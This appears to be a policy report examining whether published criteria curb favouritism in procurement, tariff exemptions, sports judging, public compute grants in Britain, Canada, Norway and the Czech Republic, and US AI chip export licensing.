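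Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a Hungarian reform that allowed a "high-discretion" procedure for contracts below a certain value. Contracts there also clustered just below that value, so Szucs estimated the effect of discretion by combining the change in the law with a model of how buyers choose a procedure. Discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with political connections. These estimates depend on the model describing buyers' behaviour fairly well, which a simple comparison at the threshold would not require.

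Moving a procurement threshold does not remove the incentive to keep contracts below it. The Czech government halved its threshold in 2012, after what Palguta and Pertold (2016), in *What does (a lack of) transparency in public procurement lead to?*, described as a loss of competition and transparency under the simplified rules for smaller contracts. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied that change and another in 2016, using data on construction contracts, political ties and firms' productivity. They found contracts concentrated just below the thresholds before and after the reforms.

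The bunching complicates Auriol's advice to let officials buy freely when a purchase is small, because officials have some control over a purchase's size. A compute scheme with a light procedure for small awards would have the same weakness if an official who wanted to help a laboratory could advise it to ask for slightly less or to split one project into two.

The Italian evidence on discretion is mixed. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2021) covers municipal public works tendered between 2009 and 2013, when a reform gave officials more discretion. The share of contracts going to politically connected firms rose, and the winning firms had lower labour productivity before they won. In a 2018 version, Baltrunaite and colleagues counted a firm as connected if a local politician was among its administrators or shareholders,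 which misses friendships and family ties.

Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, compared Italian public works contracts on either side of a threshold below which buyers could choose whom to invite to bid. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but the outcomes they could measure were no worse and may have been better. A buyer who keeps hiring the same firm may be favouring a friend or may have found that the firm finishes on time.

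The two Italian results can both be right because they measure different things. A firm with low productivity can still deliver one road on schedule. The averages may also hide large differences between buyers. An earlier version of *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* found the harm in municipalities with less competent politicians and officials and more corruption. Well-run towns seem to have used their freedom with little favouritism towards connected firms, so a study that pools all buyers could find little harm on average.

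The earlier version also found that agencies with more discretion complied less often with transparency requirements. Governments sometimes require disclosure to compensate for giving officials discretion, but in these municipalities disclosure was weaker where the public had more reason to want it.

### Tariff exemptions with published criteria

American tariff exemptions are the closest well-studied analogue to chip export licences. In both, the executive branch decides companies' applications under published but loosely worded criteria that refer to the national interest, and approval can be worth millions of dollars.

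In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods and let importers apply for exemptions for individual products. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which decided these applications, published three criteria. It was more likely to grant an exemption if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if nobody outside China could supply a substitute, and if the product was not strategically important to China. Application forms and decision letters were available on official websites.

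Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, used these records to test whether political connections affected the decisions. Companies filed 52,747 applications in four rounds. The study covered the 7,015 that had complete data and came from publicly traded firms or their subsidiaries. USTR approved 14.6 per cent of these. The researchers measured connections by each firm's lobbying spending and the donations of its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and shareholders, in the 2016 election cycle. They chose that cycle because firms did not yet know about the tariffs and could not have been donating to avoid them.

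Firms that gave more to Republicans, who controlled the executive branch, were more likely to win approval. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much firms differ) in donations to Republicans went with a rise of 3.94 percentage points in the chance of approval. A one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Democrats went with a fall of 3.40 points, and one in lobbying went with a rise of 2.15 points. For a typical company in the sample, with $7.3 billion in assets, one standard deviation in Republican donations is only about $44,000. The researchers estimated from share prices that a single approval was worth about $51 million to the median firm.

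The result for Democratic donations is the most telling part of the study. Lobbying can help a firm honestly, by giving officials facts they lack about a product, but it is much harder to explain how a donation to the opposition could make a firm's facts less convincing. The donation results also held when the researchers excluded Republican-leaning states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and when they controlled for the number of people each firm employed. The link with lobbying was weaker, and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only firms within the same state.

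One of their checks compares companies that applied for the same customs code and got different answers. This comes close to the earlier test of favouritism, in which only the connection changes. The pattern of donations and approvals held in those cases, although products under one code can differ somewhat.

The published criteria did affect decisions. Applications for products with substitutes outside China were 3.3 percentage points less likely to succeed. Fotak and colleagues also estimated that products on a list of China's strategic priorities were 67.3 points less likely to succeed, and said that USTR virtually never approved them. Their own averages do not fit this. Listed products made up 62 per cent of approved applications and 35 per cent of rejected ones, which implies that USTR approved about 23 per cent of applications for listed products and 9 per cent of the rest. The estimate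 for strategic importance is therefore best set aside, along with the claim that this criterion mattered most.

The researchers calculated that political spending added a net 94 approvals to the 928 they would otherwise have expected. Some firms gained exemptions because of their donations, while others lost them. This suggests that favouritism changed a minority of decisions and that officials otherwise paid some attention to the rules. An outsider who checked ten random approvals against the criteria might well have found nothing wrong.

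Investors seem to have known about the advantage. Over the five days around an approval, share prices rose by about 2 per cent for firms whose donations had made approval look unlikely. Firms with favourable donations saw no clear gain, presumably because the market had expected them to win. Fotak and colleagues concluded that political favours can be sold in the open. Public records made the pattern detectable, but detection does not deter favouritism unless there is a penalty.

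The study cannot prove that donations caused the approvals, because firms choose how much to give and may differ in ways the data do not capture. It also covers only one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they were only beginning to obtain data on the relatively few exemptions processed under President Joe Biden.

### The steel programme and its unrecorded meetings

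A parallel programme for exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs gave different results. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses chip exports, ran the programme. It posted applications online and invited objections, which came mostly from American steel and aluminium producers. An inspector general, a legally independent internal watchdog, oversaw the process. Congress's audit office counted about 106,000 requests, of which the department had rejected some 19,000 as incomplete or wrong. Fotak and colleagues matched 14,671 of the remaining requests to listed firms and found no link between approval and either donations or lobbying.

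They attributed the difference to better oversight and transparency, which may be correct. Publishing criteria cannot explain it alone, because both programmes did that. But the programmes also differed in generosity. Commerce approved almost 89 per cent of the matched applications, so most applicants had little reason to seek a favour. With only two programmes to compare, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

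The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General warned in *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) that officials and interested parties had discussed pending applications outside the official record. Its staff examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between March 2018 and March 2019, and officials had kept no record of what was discussed at any of them.

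The office also found signs of an unofficial appeals process. The rules made a decision final once BIS posted it, but BIS reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request when there had been no procedural error. The inspector general found no evidence that BIS then withdrew or changed any of them.

Before posting an application, BIS checked it for completeness against internal criteria. An objector wrote to the bureau about one of these criteria, and within days BIS revised it in a way that would probably lead to more rejections. The inspector general found no sign that applicants knew about the exchange or had a chance to respond. A company that had read every published rule could therefore still have failed a check that a competitor had influenced.

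The inspector general's alert described an appearance of improper influence but did not establish that any decision was corrupt. It also does not contradict the donation study, which measured what applicants spent, whereas the incidents in the alert involved objectors, who wanted BIS to refuse the exemptions. Fotak and colleagues treated the number of objections as one of the programme's legitimate criteria, so if a well-connected steel producer got its way by objecting, their test would have classed the decision as following the rules.

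The same applies to chip licensing, where some of the people who would benefit from a refusal may never apply for a licence themselves. A study that compares only exporters who were granted licences with those who were refused would miss their influence.

### Judges whose marks are public

Sport lets researchers study the marks that individual assessors give, which procurement data rarely contain. The assessors' connections are also easy to observe, because judges and athletes have nationalities.

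In ski jumping, five judges award points for style. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) summarises research by Bouwens, Hofmann and Lechner, who found that having a compatriot among the judges added at least 0.3 points to an athlete's style score. They calculated that this small advantage could change almost 20 per cent of final rankings. A modest bias can decide many results when competitors are close together, as applicants near the cut-off for a compute grant often are.

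After a figure skating judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. This was meant to deter judges from trading votes, since they could no longer check that the others had voted as agreed. In 2014 the economist Eric Zitzewitz reported that the reform had not reduced national bias, and that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel had grown slightly.

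Secrecy about marks thus failed to protect skaters from favouritism, but naming the judges again did not remove the bias either. The union resumed naming them in the 2016–17 season, saying this would make it possible to trace bias. BuzzFeed News then collected the scores for more than 1,600 performances, from every major international competition between October 2016 and December 2017. On average, judges gave skaters from their own country 3.4 points more than the rest of the panel did, after allowing for how generously they marked other skaters. On a panel of nine whose marks were simply averaged, one such judge would raise a skater's score by a little under 0.4 points.

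None of this evidence comes from a clean experiment, because the union introduced anonymity together with other large changes to the scoring system, and the BuzzFeed figures have no matching estimate from the years when judging was anonymous. The BuzzFeed figures show that considerable bias can persist despite publication, but not whether it would have been larger if the scores had not been published.

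In *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, Braeunig (2025) used 25,164 marks from figure skating and snowboarding at the 2022 Winter Olympics to study why judges' bias towards compatriots survives in some sports and not others. Countries that supply judges may also have better athletes, so he compared each mark with those the other judges gave the same performance, and adjusted for some judges being more generous to everyone. The bias was significantly stronger among skating judges and negligible among snowboarding judges, even though the marks he used from both sports were public. The snowboarding result is based on only eight judges, who gave 222 marks to compatriots.

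Braeunig's explanation is that skaters and their judges grow up in the same national clubs, whereas snowboarders and their judges belong to an international community from the start. Skating judges also depend on their national federations for future assignments. Published marks let journalists look for bias, but they also let a federation check whether its judge favoured its skaters. Disclosure may therefore lose some of its deterrent effect, because people who want a favour can confirm that they received it.

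Reviewers of compute grants may be in a similar position if they work in a small national field and rely on senior colleagues for jobs and references. Publishing their marks by name would expose biased reviewers, but it would also let powerful colleagues see who had marked their laboratories down. A scheme could avoid this by publishing the marks without names and letting an auditor see both.

### How closely AI allocation resembles these settings

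No study has measured how publishing criteria affects favouritism in allocating compute, chips or model access. How far the older evidence from procurement, tariff exemptions and judging applies depends on how similar those decisions are to these.

| Setting | Repetition | Can outsiders measure quality? | What outsiders can see | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European public works | Thousands of similar contracts | Largely, through price and finished work | Calls for tenders and winners, though sometimes not owners | Several bidders, sometimes one |
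| Tariff exemptions | Tens of thousands of applications | Partly, such as whether substitutes exist | Criteria, applications and decisions | No fixed number of winners |
| Figure skating | The same judges mark many performances | Only by comparing judges | Every mark, with judges' names since 2016 | One ranking per event |
| Compute grants | Periodic calls | Partly, often years later | Criteria, and in some countries winners | Many research groups and small firms |
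| Chip export licences | Repeated dealings with the same exporters | Hardly, since security effects are often hidden | Conditions and some totals | A few exporters, more buyers |
| Early model access | New and irregular | Partly, through software flaws repaired | Very little | Selected organisations |

As with public works, a government can advertise a call for compute grants widely, and the Italian results suggest that doing so would attract more applicants. In the Italian auctions, however, the benefit of extra competition was a lower price, and a free grant of GPU-hours has no price to lower. More applicants would help only if reviewers could recognise the better projects, and studies of judged sports may be a better guide to that than studies of public works.

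Bad decisions are also easier to detect when their quality can be measured. Szucs, like Baltrunaite and colleagues, could show that discretion had led to worse choices by using data on the winning firms' productivity. There is no comparable measure of whether a chip sale has damaged national security. A bad licensing decision may stay secret for years, and officials can defend a favour to an exporter by citing intelligence that nobody else is allowed to read.

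BIS handles both chip licences and steel exemptions, and the two kinds of decision are similar. The unrecorded meetings of 2018 and 2019 are evidence of how it has worked under published rules, though its staff and procedures may have changed since. A tariff exemption covered every firm that imported the same product, including the winner's competitors, whereas an export licence benefits the exporter that holds it and the buyers it names. A favour in licensing is therefore more valuable to the company that receives it, and companies probably have a stronger incentive to seek one.

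Researchers can detect favouritism in approval figures only if there are enough applications. Suppose that officials approve 14.6 per cent of ordinary applicants, as USTR did, and that the approval rate for connected applicants is 4 percentage points higher, about the size of the donation effect. A researcher would need roughly 1,350 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. The British open access call could support at most 160 projects, given its total budget of GPU-hours and its minimum award. Favouritism as strong as that in the tariff programme could continue there for years without being detected in the results.

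Stronger favouritism would be easier to detect. If connected applicants were 20 percentage points more likely to win, about 70 applications each from connected and unconnected applicants would be enough, provided the scheme named the losers as well as the winners. For chip licences, even a large effect would be hard to detect by comparing exporters, because Nvidia and AMD differ in size, products and customers as well as in political connections. Researchers would have to compare the Chinese buyers instead. For early access to frontier models, researchers do not yet have a list of applicants.

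## Compute grants: published criteria and expert review

Governments have largely modelled compute grants on research funding. They publish criteria, ask experts to mark the applications and leave the award decisions to officials. But the published criteria apply only to computing time awarded by competition, and they rarely specify how an application's marks determine the hours it receives.

### One application through the British system

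Suppose a university group wants 400,000 GPU-hours to train a model of the plasma in a fusion reactor. It applies to the AI for Science call, which the UK government opened in November 2025 with a deadline one month later.

UKRI first checks that the group is eligible. Under the UK government's rules for the call, an academic project lead must be at least a lecturer, with a contract that outlasts the six-month project. One person can lead only one application, but a university can submit any number. Each request must be for 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours. The call has 8 million GPU-hours to allocate, enough for 8 to 40 projects.

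Reviewers then judge the application on four criteria:

1. It fits a priority area and is likely to produce credible results.
2. It is highly ambitious, or offers an opportunity that would not exist without the public supercomputers.
3. The team has used GPUs before and can show that further progress depends on having more of them.
4. The team has considered ethics and responsible research.

The third criterion is the easiest to verify, because past use leaves records. It also shuts out newcomers unless they can get a small award first. For an earlier route, UKRI expected applicants to have used one of its two starter awards. Whoever decides on small awards therefore influences who can compete for large ones.

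Two independent panellists appointed by the organisers review each application, which then goes into one of three tiers. Top-tier projects get compute first, and a partial lottery can decide which middle-tier projects get what is left. Staff from UKRI and the science ministry make the final decision.

The call does not give the minimum mark for entering the lottery or the mark at which the top tier begins. Suppose the fusion group averages 4.1 out of 5, and half of the middle tier will win. If the top tier starts at 4.0, the group is almost certain of an award. If it starts at 4.2, the group has a 50 per cent chance. An official who sets the boundary after seeing the marks could nearly double a friend's chances without altering a mark or interfering with the lottery.

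UKRI and the ministry keep some discretion after the award. They can pause a project's access to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", and the call defines neither term. They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

### Applicants who mark each other

For the 2026 open access call, UKRI replaced appointed panellists with distributed peer review, in which applicants mark one another's proposals. It had tried the method on an earlier compute route. Under the UK government's June 2026 guidance, each applicant reviews up to five proposals within three to four weeks. According to the guidance, the method could make peer review more democratic by giving applicants faster, better and more consistent feedback, and reduces the work of recruiting reviewers and convening panels.

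The method also takes the choice of reviewers away from officials. An official who appoints two panellists can pick people likely to favour a particular laboratory, and each panellist has half the say. With five reviewers drawn from the applicants, each has about a fifth.

Reviewers give every proposal between one and five stars. A five-star proposal meets all the criteria exceptionally well and has no weaknesses, a three-star proposal meets most of them acceptably, and a one-star proposal meets none adequately. A single rating covers all four criteria, so each reviewer has to decide privately how much weight to give each criterion. A proposal with excellent science that ignores ethics fits none of the definitions well, so one reviewer might give it four stars and another two, and both could defend their choice.

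Applicants may mark down their rivals to get ahead. Suppose your average rating is 4.0, and a rival has ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 4 from other reviewers. The rival deserves a 4 from you, which would bring its average to 4.2. If you give it a 1 instead, its average falls to 3.6 and you move ahead.

The UK government tries to stop applicants from unfairly marking down their rivals by dividing applicants into pools with separate budgets. Applicants' reviews cannot affect the ranking of their own proposals, so marking somebody down does not help them win in that round. UKRI can also reject the application of anyone who consistently gives poor or unsubstantiated scores. Reviewers are advised to write at least 250 words on each proposal, which makes an unfair mark harder to justify.

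Separate pools do less to stop reviewers from helping their friends. In a single pool, an applicant who gave a friend a generous mark might lose an award to that friend, but with separate pools the mark doesn't affect the reviewer's own chances. UKRI avoids "obvious" conflicts of interest when it assigns proposals, and it tells reviewers to declare others only if they feel the conflict prevents an objective opinion. Random assignment may be the best protection. If a pool holds 100 proposals and UKRI assigns five to each reviewer at random, a reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of getting a particular friend's proposal. Adding two stars to one of the proposal's five marks would then raise its average by only 0.4. The chance of getting a friend's proposal would be much higher in a small field where UKRI matched proposals to reviewers by expertise.

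A start-up may also have reasons unrelated to its own application to mark down a commercial competitor. If it gave one harsh review among five, it would probably escape the penalty for consistently poor scores. It also reads its competitor's plans, although the rules forbid it to use them.

Officials keep some control over the result because they divide the budget between the pools. If two pools each get 4 million GPU-hours, but applicants ask for 8 million from one and 16 million from the other, the first pool can meet half of its demand and the second only a quarter. Under the call, each pool's budget is a proportion of the total, but the call does not specify how officials will set that proportion.

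### Reviewers who know the field

Under both British methods, someone has to decide how close a reviewer should be to the work. The economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied this question at the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent committee members had more influence than temporary ones, so Li could compare applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. Li measured a proposal's quality by later publications and citations on the same topic, including those from applicants who had not won funding.

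Reviewers were better informed about proposals in their own area, but also biased in favour of them. On average, their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt, so a funder that insisted on reviewers from other areas could choose worse projects.

A reviewer who prefers their own field is not necessarily showing favouritism, since they may sincerely think it is the most important. But the preference can have the same effect as favouritism if one laboratory dominates the field. Self-declaration is also likely to miss this bias, because people who overrate their own field usually believe they are being objective.

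Canada's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep out reviewers with personal ties to applicants without losing expertise. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide* bars reviewers from marking applicants from their own department, anyone they have published with in the past two years, and supervisors or students from the past five. It also bars them from marking close friends and public opponents. They may mark an applicant from the same university if the two do not know each other. These rules are easier to check than a reviewer's own sense of being objective, and an auditor could find many violations from publication records alone.

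Canada's rules on reviewing rivals are looser. Reviewers who have applied to the committee they serve on have a conflict of interest only with their own application, so they can mark proposals that compete with it. Britain tried to prevent this with separate pools. The temptation to mark rivals down is probably weaker in Canada because of how the country allocates compute.

### How marks become hours

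Canada's Resource Allocation Competition publishes the weight given to each criterion, which the British calls leave out. For ordinary research projects, the methods count for 70 per cent and the team's management and computing expertise for 30. For projects that provide an online platform to other researchers, the split is 50-50. Reviewers mark on a scale up to 5.0, with a written definition for each band, and an application that scores 2.0 or less gets nothing.

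Most of the other applicants get part of what they asked for. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada received 702 applications in 2025 and met 31 per cent of the demand for GPUs. It scales down requests for ordinary processors according to each application's score and size.

Scaling awards to scores makes a small favour less valuable. Suppose each extra mark brings an applicant another 10 per cent of its request. If a group requests 100,000 GPU-hours and a friendly reviewer raises its score by 0.2, the group gains 2,000 hours. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the same 0.2 could bring a group near the cut-off the full 100,000. Marking down one rival among hundreds is also less worthwhile, because the hours the rival loses are shared among many other applicants.

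The drawback is that applicants who expect to receive a third of what they request have a reason to ask for three times what they need. The Canadian organisers report that most applicants ask for too many GPUs and then leave some unused. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating needs, but the incentive to inflate requests may also contribute. Technical staff check each new request for efficiency and plausibility, and a group's earlier use counts when it applies again.

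Even the Canadian rule leaves discretion over GPUs, which are scarcer than ordinary processors. The organisers consider the score, the technical justification, past use, the research area and the size of the group, but do not publish how much each one counts. Trillium, a cluster in Toronto, had 2,928 units of GPU capacity. Applicants requested 3,766 units, and the organisers allocated 1,277. There may be a good technical reason for leaving the other 1,651 unallocated, but it is not clear from the published totals. Any researcher with an account can use idle capacity through the ordinary queue.

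Groups that already hold awards have an advantage even under published rules. In Canada, some of them can renew through a "fast track" by submitting a short progress report, which gets a technical review but no new scientific review. If a biased panel made the original award, the renewal may extend that favouritism into later years.

In the United States, compute awards can rely on another funder's review. ACCESS, a programme that allocates time on research computers, many of them funded by the National Science Foundation, does not reassess the scientific merit of a project that has won a peer-reviewed grant elsewhere. It checks whether the methods are suitable, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, and whether the project will use the machines efficiently. Researchers can have a separate allocation for each funded grant, but those without funding can have only one.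 Relying on the earlier review avoids assessing the same science twice, but researchers who win more grants get more chances to obtain compute.

Except for the largest projects, an ACCESS award consists of credits that researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. The organisation that runs the machine can approve, change or decline the exchange, depending on whether the work suits the machine and whether the machine has room for it. An outsider who sees only the credit award would miss this second decision.

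Canada and ACCESS both publish the winners' names, institutions and project summaries, and Canada also lists the resources awarded to each project. In 2025 Canada valued a year of its standard GPU unit at C$1,167, based on the average cost of providing the machines, which puts the GPU awards at about C$16 million in total. Commercial prices may be higher, in which case a grant given as a favour would be worth more to the applicant than its published value. Both schemes keep unsuccessful applications and reviewers' comments confidential.

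Norway's records would be more useful for detecting favouritism. Sigma2's *Guidelines for Resource Allocation on the National E-infrastructure* require the criteria to be public before researchers apply. After each meeting, the allocation committee lists every proposal, with what the applicant asked for, what it got and a brief reason. The same process covers Norway's access to LUMI, a supercomputer in the European EuroHPC partnership.

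### A Czech rule for small requests

Reviewing every small request takes a lot of work, so most schemes use a simpler procedure for these. In Norway, Sigma2's administrators can decide alone on allocations below 2 per cent of a system's available capacity. As the procurement studies showed, a threshold like this tempts people to split a large request into small ones. Sigma2 guards against this by adding up extra allocations over the period and sending them to the committee once the total passes 2 per cent.

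Unusually, the Czech national supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations, exempts the smallest requests from scientific review, up to a combined 10 per cent of all the capacity requested. After a technical check, each exempt project gets the average score of the reviewed projects.

IT4Innovations combines the reviewers' score with the applicant's record. It divides the reviewers' marks by the maximum of 30 and averages the result with the applicant's number of publications per completed project over three years, capped at one. It then multiplies that average by the share of past computing time that the applicant used. Projects receive their full requests in order of final score until capacity runs out.

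The invented example below shows what this rewards. The reviewed projects average 20 points out of 30, or 0.67 of the maximum. The strong proposals deserve 27 points and the weak ones 15.

| Project | Review score | Publications per project | Past time used | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong proposal, large request | 0.90 | 1.0 | 60 per cent | 0.57 |
| Strong proposal, small request | 0.67 | 1.0 | 60 per cent | 0.50 |
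| Weak proposal, large request | 0.50 | 0.5 | 100 per cent | 0.50 |
| Weak proposal, small request | 0.67 | 0.5 | 100 per cent | 0.58 |

Small requests get an average score, which helps weak proposals and hurts strong ones. In this example the weak small project ranks first, partly because its team used all its earlier computing time. A team can raise its usage by planning well, but also by running unnecessary jobs.

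The rule partly protects against splitting. Exempt projects can never account for more than 10 per cent of the capacity requested, and applicants cannot know the exact threshold in advance because it depends on what everyone else requests. Splitting also increases the number of completed projects. If a team with one publication turned one project into four, its ratio would fall from 1 to 0.25, while the ratio of a team with four publications would stay at 1. The rule therefore discourages splitting mostly among less productive groups.

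Small requests receive no scientific marks, so nobody can use marks to favour an applicant. The main opening for favouritism is the allocation committee's right to depart from its method, or change it, at its own discretion.

### Hours outside the open competition

A government has to decide how much compute each access route will get before reviewers see any application. In Britain, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* set aside 6 million GPU-hours for the fellows. They all start with equal access, and those who need more can use what others leave. Researchers therefore compete for these hours mainly by applying for the fellowship.

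The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (April 2026) named six companies that would receive compute through the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million government fund that invests in British start-ups. They were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The government said they had won an open and competitive call. The announcement described each company's work but did not give their scores, the hours of compute each received or the names of the companies that lost.

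Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists the criteria for its compute grants as strategic relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a real need for compute. Each start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours. Judging "strategic relevance" gives selectors much more discretion than testing past GPU use would. In a pilot call, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, the UK government promised that an independent panel of AI researchers would judge applications. The fund's description of its current offer does not mention such a panel.

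Demand far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI's 5,448 GPUs, running continuously, could supply about 48 million GPU-hours in a year. The fund responded by doubling the compute for its start-ups. Unless the government adds machines, this leaves less for the other routes. The decision to double may well matter more to a university group than the marks its own application receives, but no published criteria govern it.

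The maximum award is also large compared with other users' allocations. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects in the machine's first year. Even if the machine had run at full capacity, those projects could have averaged at most about 48,000 GPU-hours each, roughly a twentieth of what one start-up can receive from the fund.

The fund has agreed a right of first refusal with several compute recipients, which lets it take up a future investment in them before others can. The government argues that this lets the public share in the gains. It also gives the fund a reason to award compute to companies it wants to invest in, even if others would make better use of it. This is not favouritism if investment returns are part of the scheme's purpose, but that broader purpose makes favouritism harder to recognise.

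Start-up investing is a small field, so the people who understand it best often have ties to applicants. The fund's chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reported that at the launch he described meeting a company's founders on a Monday and deciding on the Wednesday. That decision was about an investment, not a compute award. Such speed helps a start-up that is raising money, but leaves little time to compare it with rivals or check for conflicts of interest.

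In May 2026 a member of parliament asked what the government had done about potential conflicts of interest involving the fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, including her earlier venture capital roles and personal connections. The minister replied that Ashman had been the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a five-stage process, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) adds that ministers had no part in the appointment and that she stays out of decisions affecting her personal or financial interests. The ministry's most senior civil servant agreed these arrangements. The statement does not list those interests or the decisions she has stayed out of, so outsiders have to trust that the arrangements work. Neither the question nor the chair's other job is evidence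 that the fund has favoured anyone.

### Has anyone checked?

No audit or study appears to have tested whether any of these schemes favours connected applicants. There is also no established measure of how concentrated their awards are. A researcher could add up each university's hours from Canada's list of winners, but a large share might only mean that the university employs many researchers who need GPUs.

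Data on losing applications would allow a proper test. Canada receives about 700 applications a year, so four rounds would provide about 2,800, roughly the number needed to detect an advantage as large as the one in the American tariff programme if half of the applicants had connections. The test might need fewer because Canada's awards vary in size, which gives more information than a simple yes or no. Researchers would need the scores and the size of each request, which the organisers could share in confidence without publishing the losers' names.

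## Chip export licences: published rules and confidential decisions

The US government publishes detailed rules for exporting AI chips, including limits on how fast a chip's memory may be. But it keeps its decisions on individual applications almost entirely secret, so rivals and journalists cannot normally find out who applied for a licence, who got one or why. In November 2026 a congressional committee released some of the records, which showed in unusual detail how officials had applied the rules.

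### How an application moves through the government

If Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company, it applies to BIS through an online system, names the buyer and attaches the evidence the rules require. BIS then decides together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, according to a BIS statement reported in Al Arabiya English's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). A 1995 executive order gave those departments 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and let any department that disagreed with the result appeal to committees of more senior officials.

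Involving four departments makes it harder for one official to favour an applicant. But appeals bring the decision closer to political appointees, whom a large company can probably reach more easily than a small one can.

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. In the first quarter of 2022 it ruled on 242 applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It approved 192, denied 19 and returned 31. As BIS pointed out, exporters mostly apply when they have a good chance of success, so an approval rate of 79 per cent does not prove that the review was lax. Approvals also overstate sales, because licences generally last four years and exporters do not fully use many of them.

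### What the January 2026 rule requires

To qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

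The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X scores 20,919, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which is only 0.4 per cent below the limit. A limit of 20,000 would have let Nvidia apply but excluded AMD. BIS seems to have set the limit to fit two existing products, which is consistent with President Trump's decision in late 2025 to let both companies sell to China. This is tailoring, though it was done openly and helped two competitors rather than one.

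The exporter must also provide nine certifications. The table groups them by subject and shows which ones an outsider could check.

| Subject | What the exporter must provide | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Specifications, and an explanation of any change since launch | Mostly, from product data |
| Volume | Evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of US sales of the same chip | Only if the company publishes sales by product and country |
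| US supply | Data showing that exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them | Hardly |
| End use | Confirmation that no military, intelligence or weapons user is involved | Partly, from corporate records |
| Remote access | The buyer's customer checks, and a list of remote users in China and seven other places | No |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's arrangements | No |
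| Testing | Confirmation that an independent American laboratory will test every shipment | No |

The volume cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of the chip's American sales since launch. Nvidia and AMD together asked for licences covering 3.4 million chips, so they would have needed American sales of at least 6.8 million to ship them all. Chinese buyers therefore compete for a limited allowance, and Nvidia can influence who gets it by choosing which customers to apply for first.

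The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can choose a sample from each batch to test. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason". Revocation suspends case-by-case review for each exporter that uses the laboratory until that exporter finds another.

An exporter that meets all these conditions gets a case-by-case review, but BIS and the other departments can still refuse a licence, and the rule does not list the factors they will weigh. If somebody leaked a complete application, an outsider might be able to show that BIS had approved it in breach of the rule. But an outsider could never show that a refusal broke the rule, so an official who wanted to help one company could safely refuse its competitor a licence.

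BIS did not ask for public comments before issuing the rule, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the requirement to do so. A company without contacts in the government had no formal chance to object to the limits BIS had set.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

When the government publishes a technical limit, chip designers can aim just below it. US rules from October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same computing power as its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. It did much the same with the H800, a version of its faster H100.

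The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the new rule dropped the limit on data exchange, so slowing a chip's data exchange no longer helped to avoid the controls. The rule also limited "performance density", or processing performance relative to the chip's size, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

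Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 for processing performance. For a chip of its density, the controls began at 2,400.

The A800 is the clearer example of gaming the rule, since it gave buyers nearly everything the rule was meant to deny them. The H20 had only about 15 per cent of the H100's processing score, so the revised limit did reduce what China could buy. Fast memory still made the H20 useful for running trained models.

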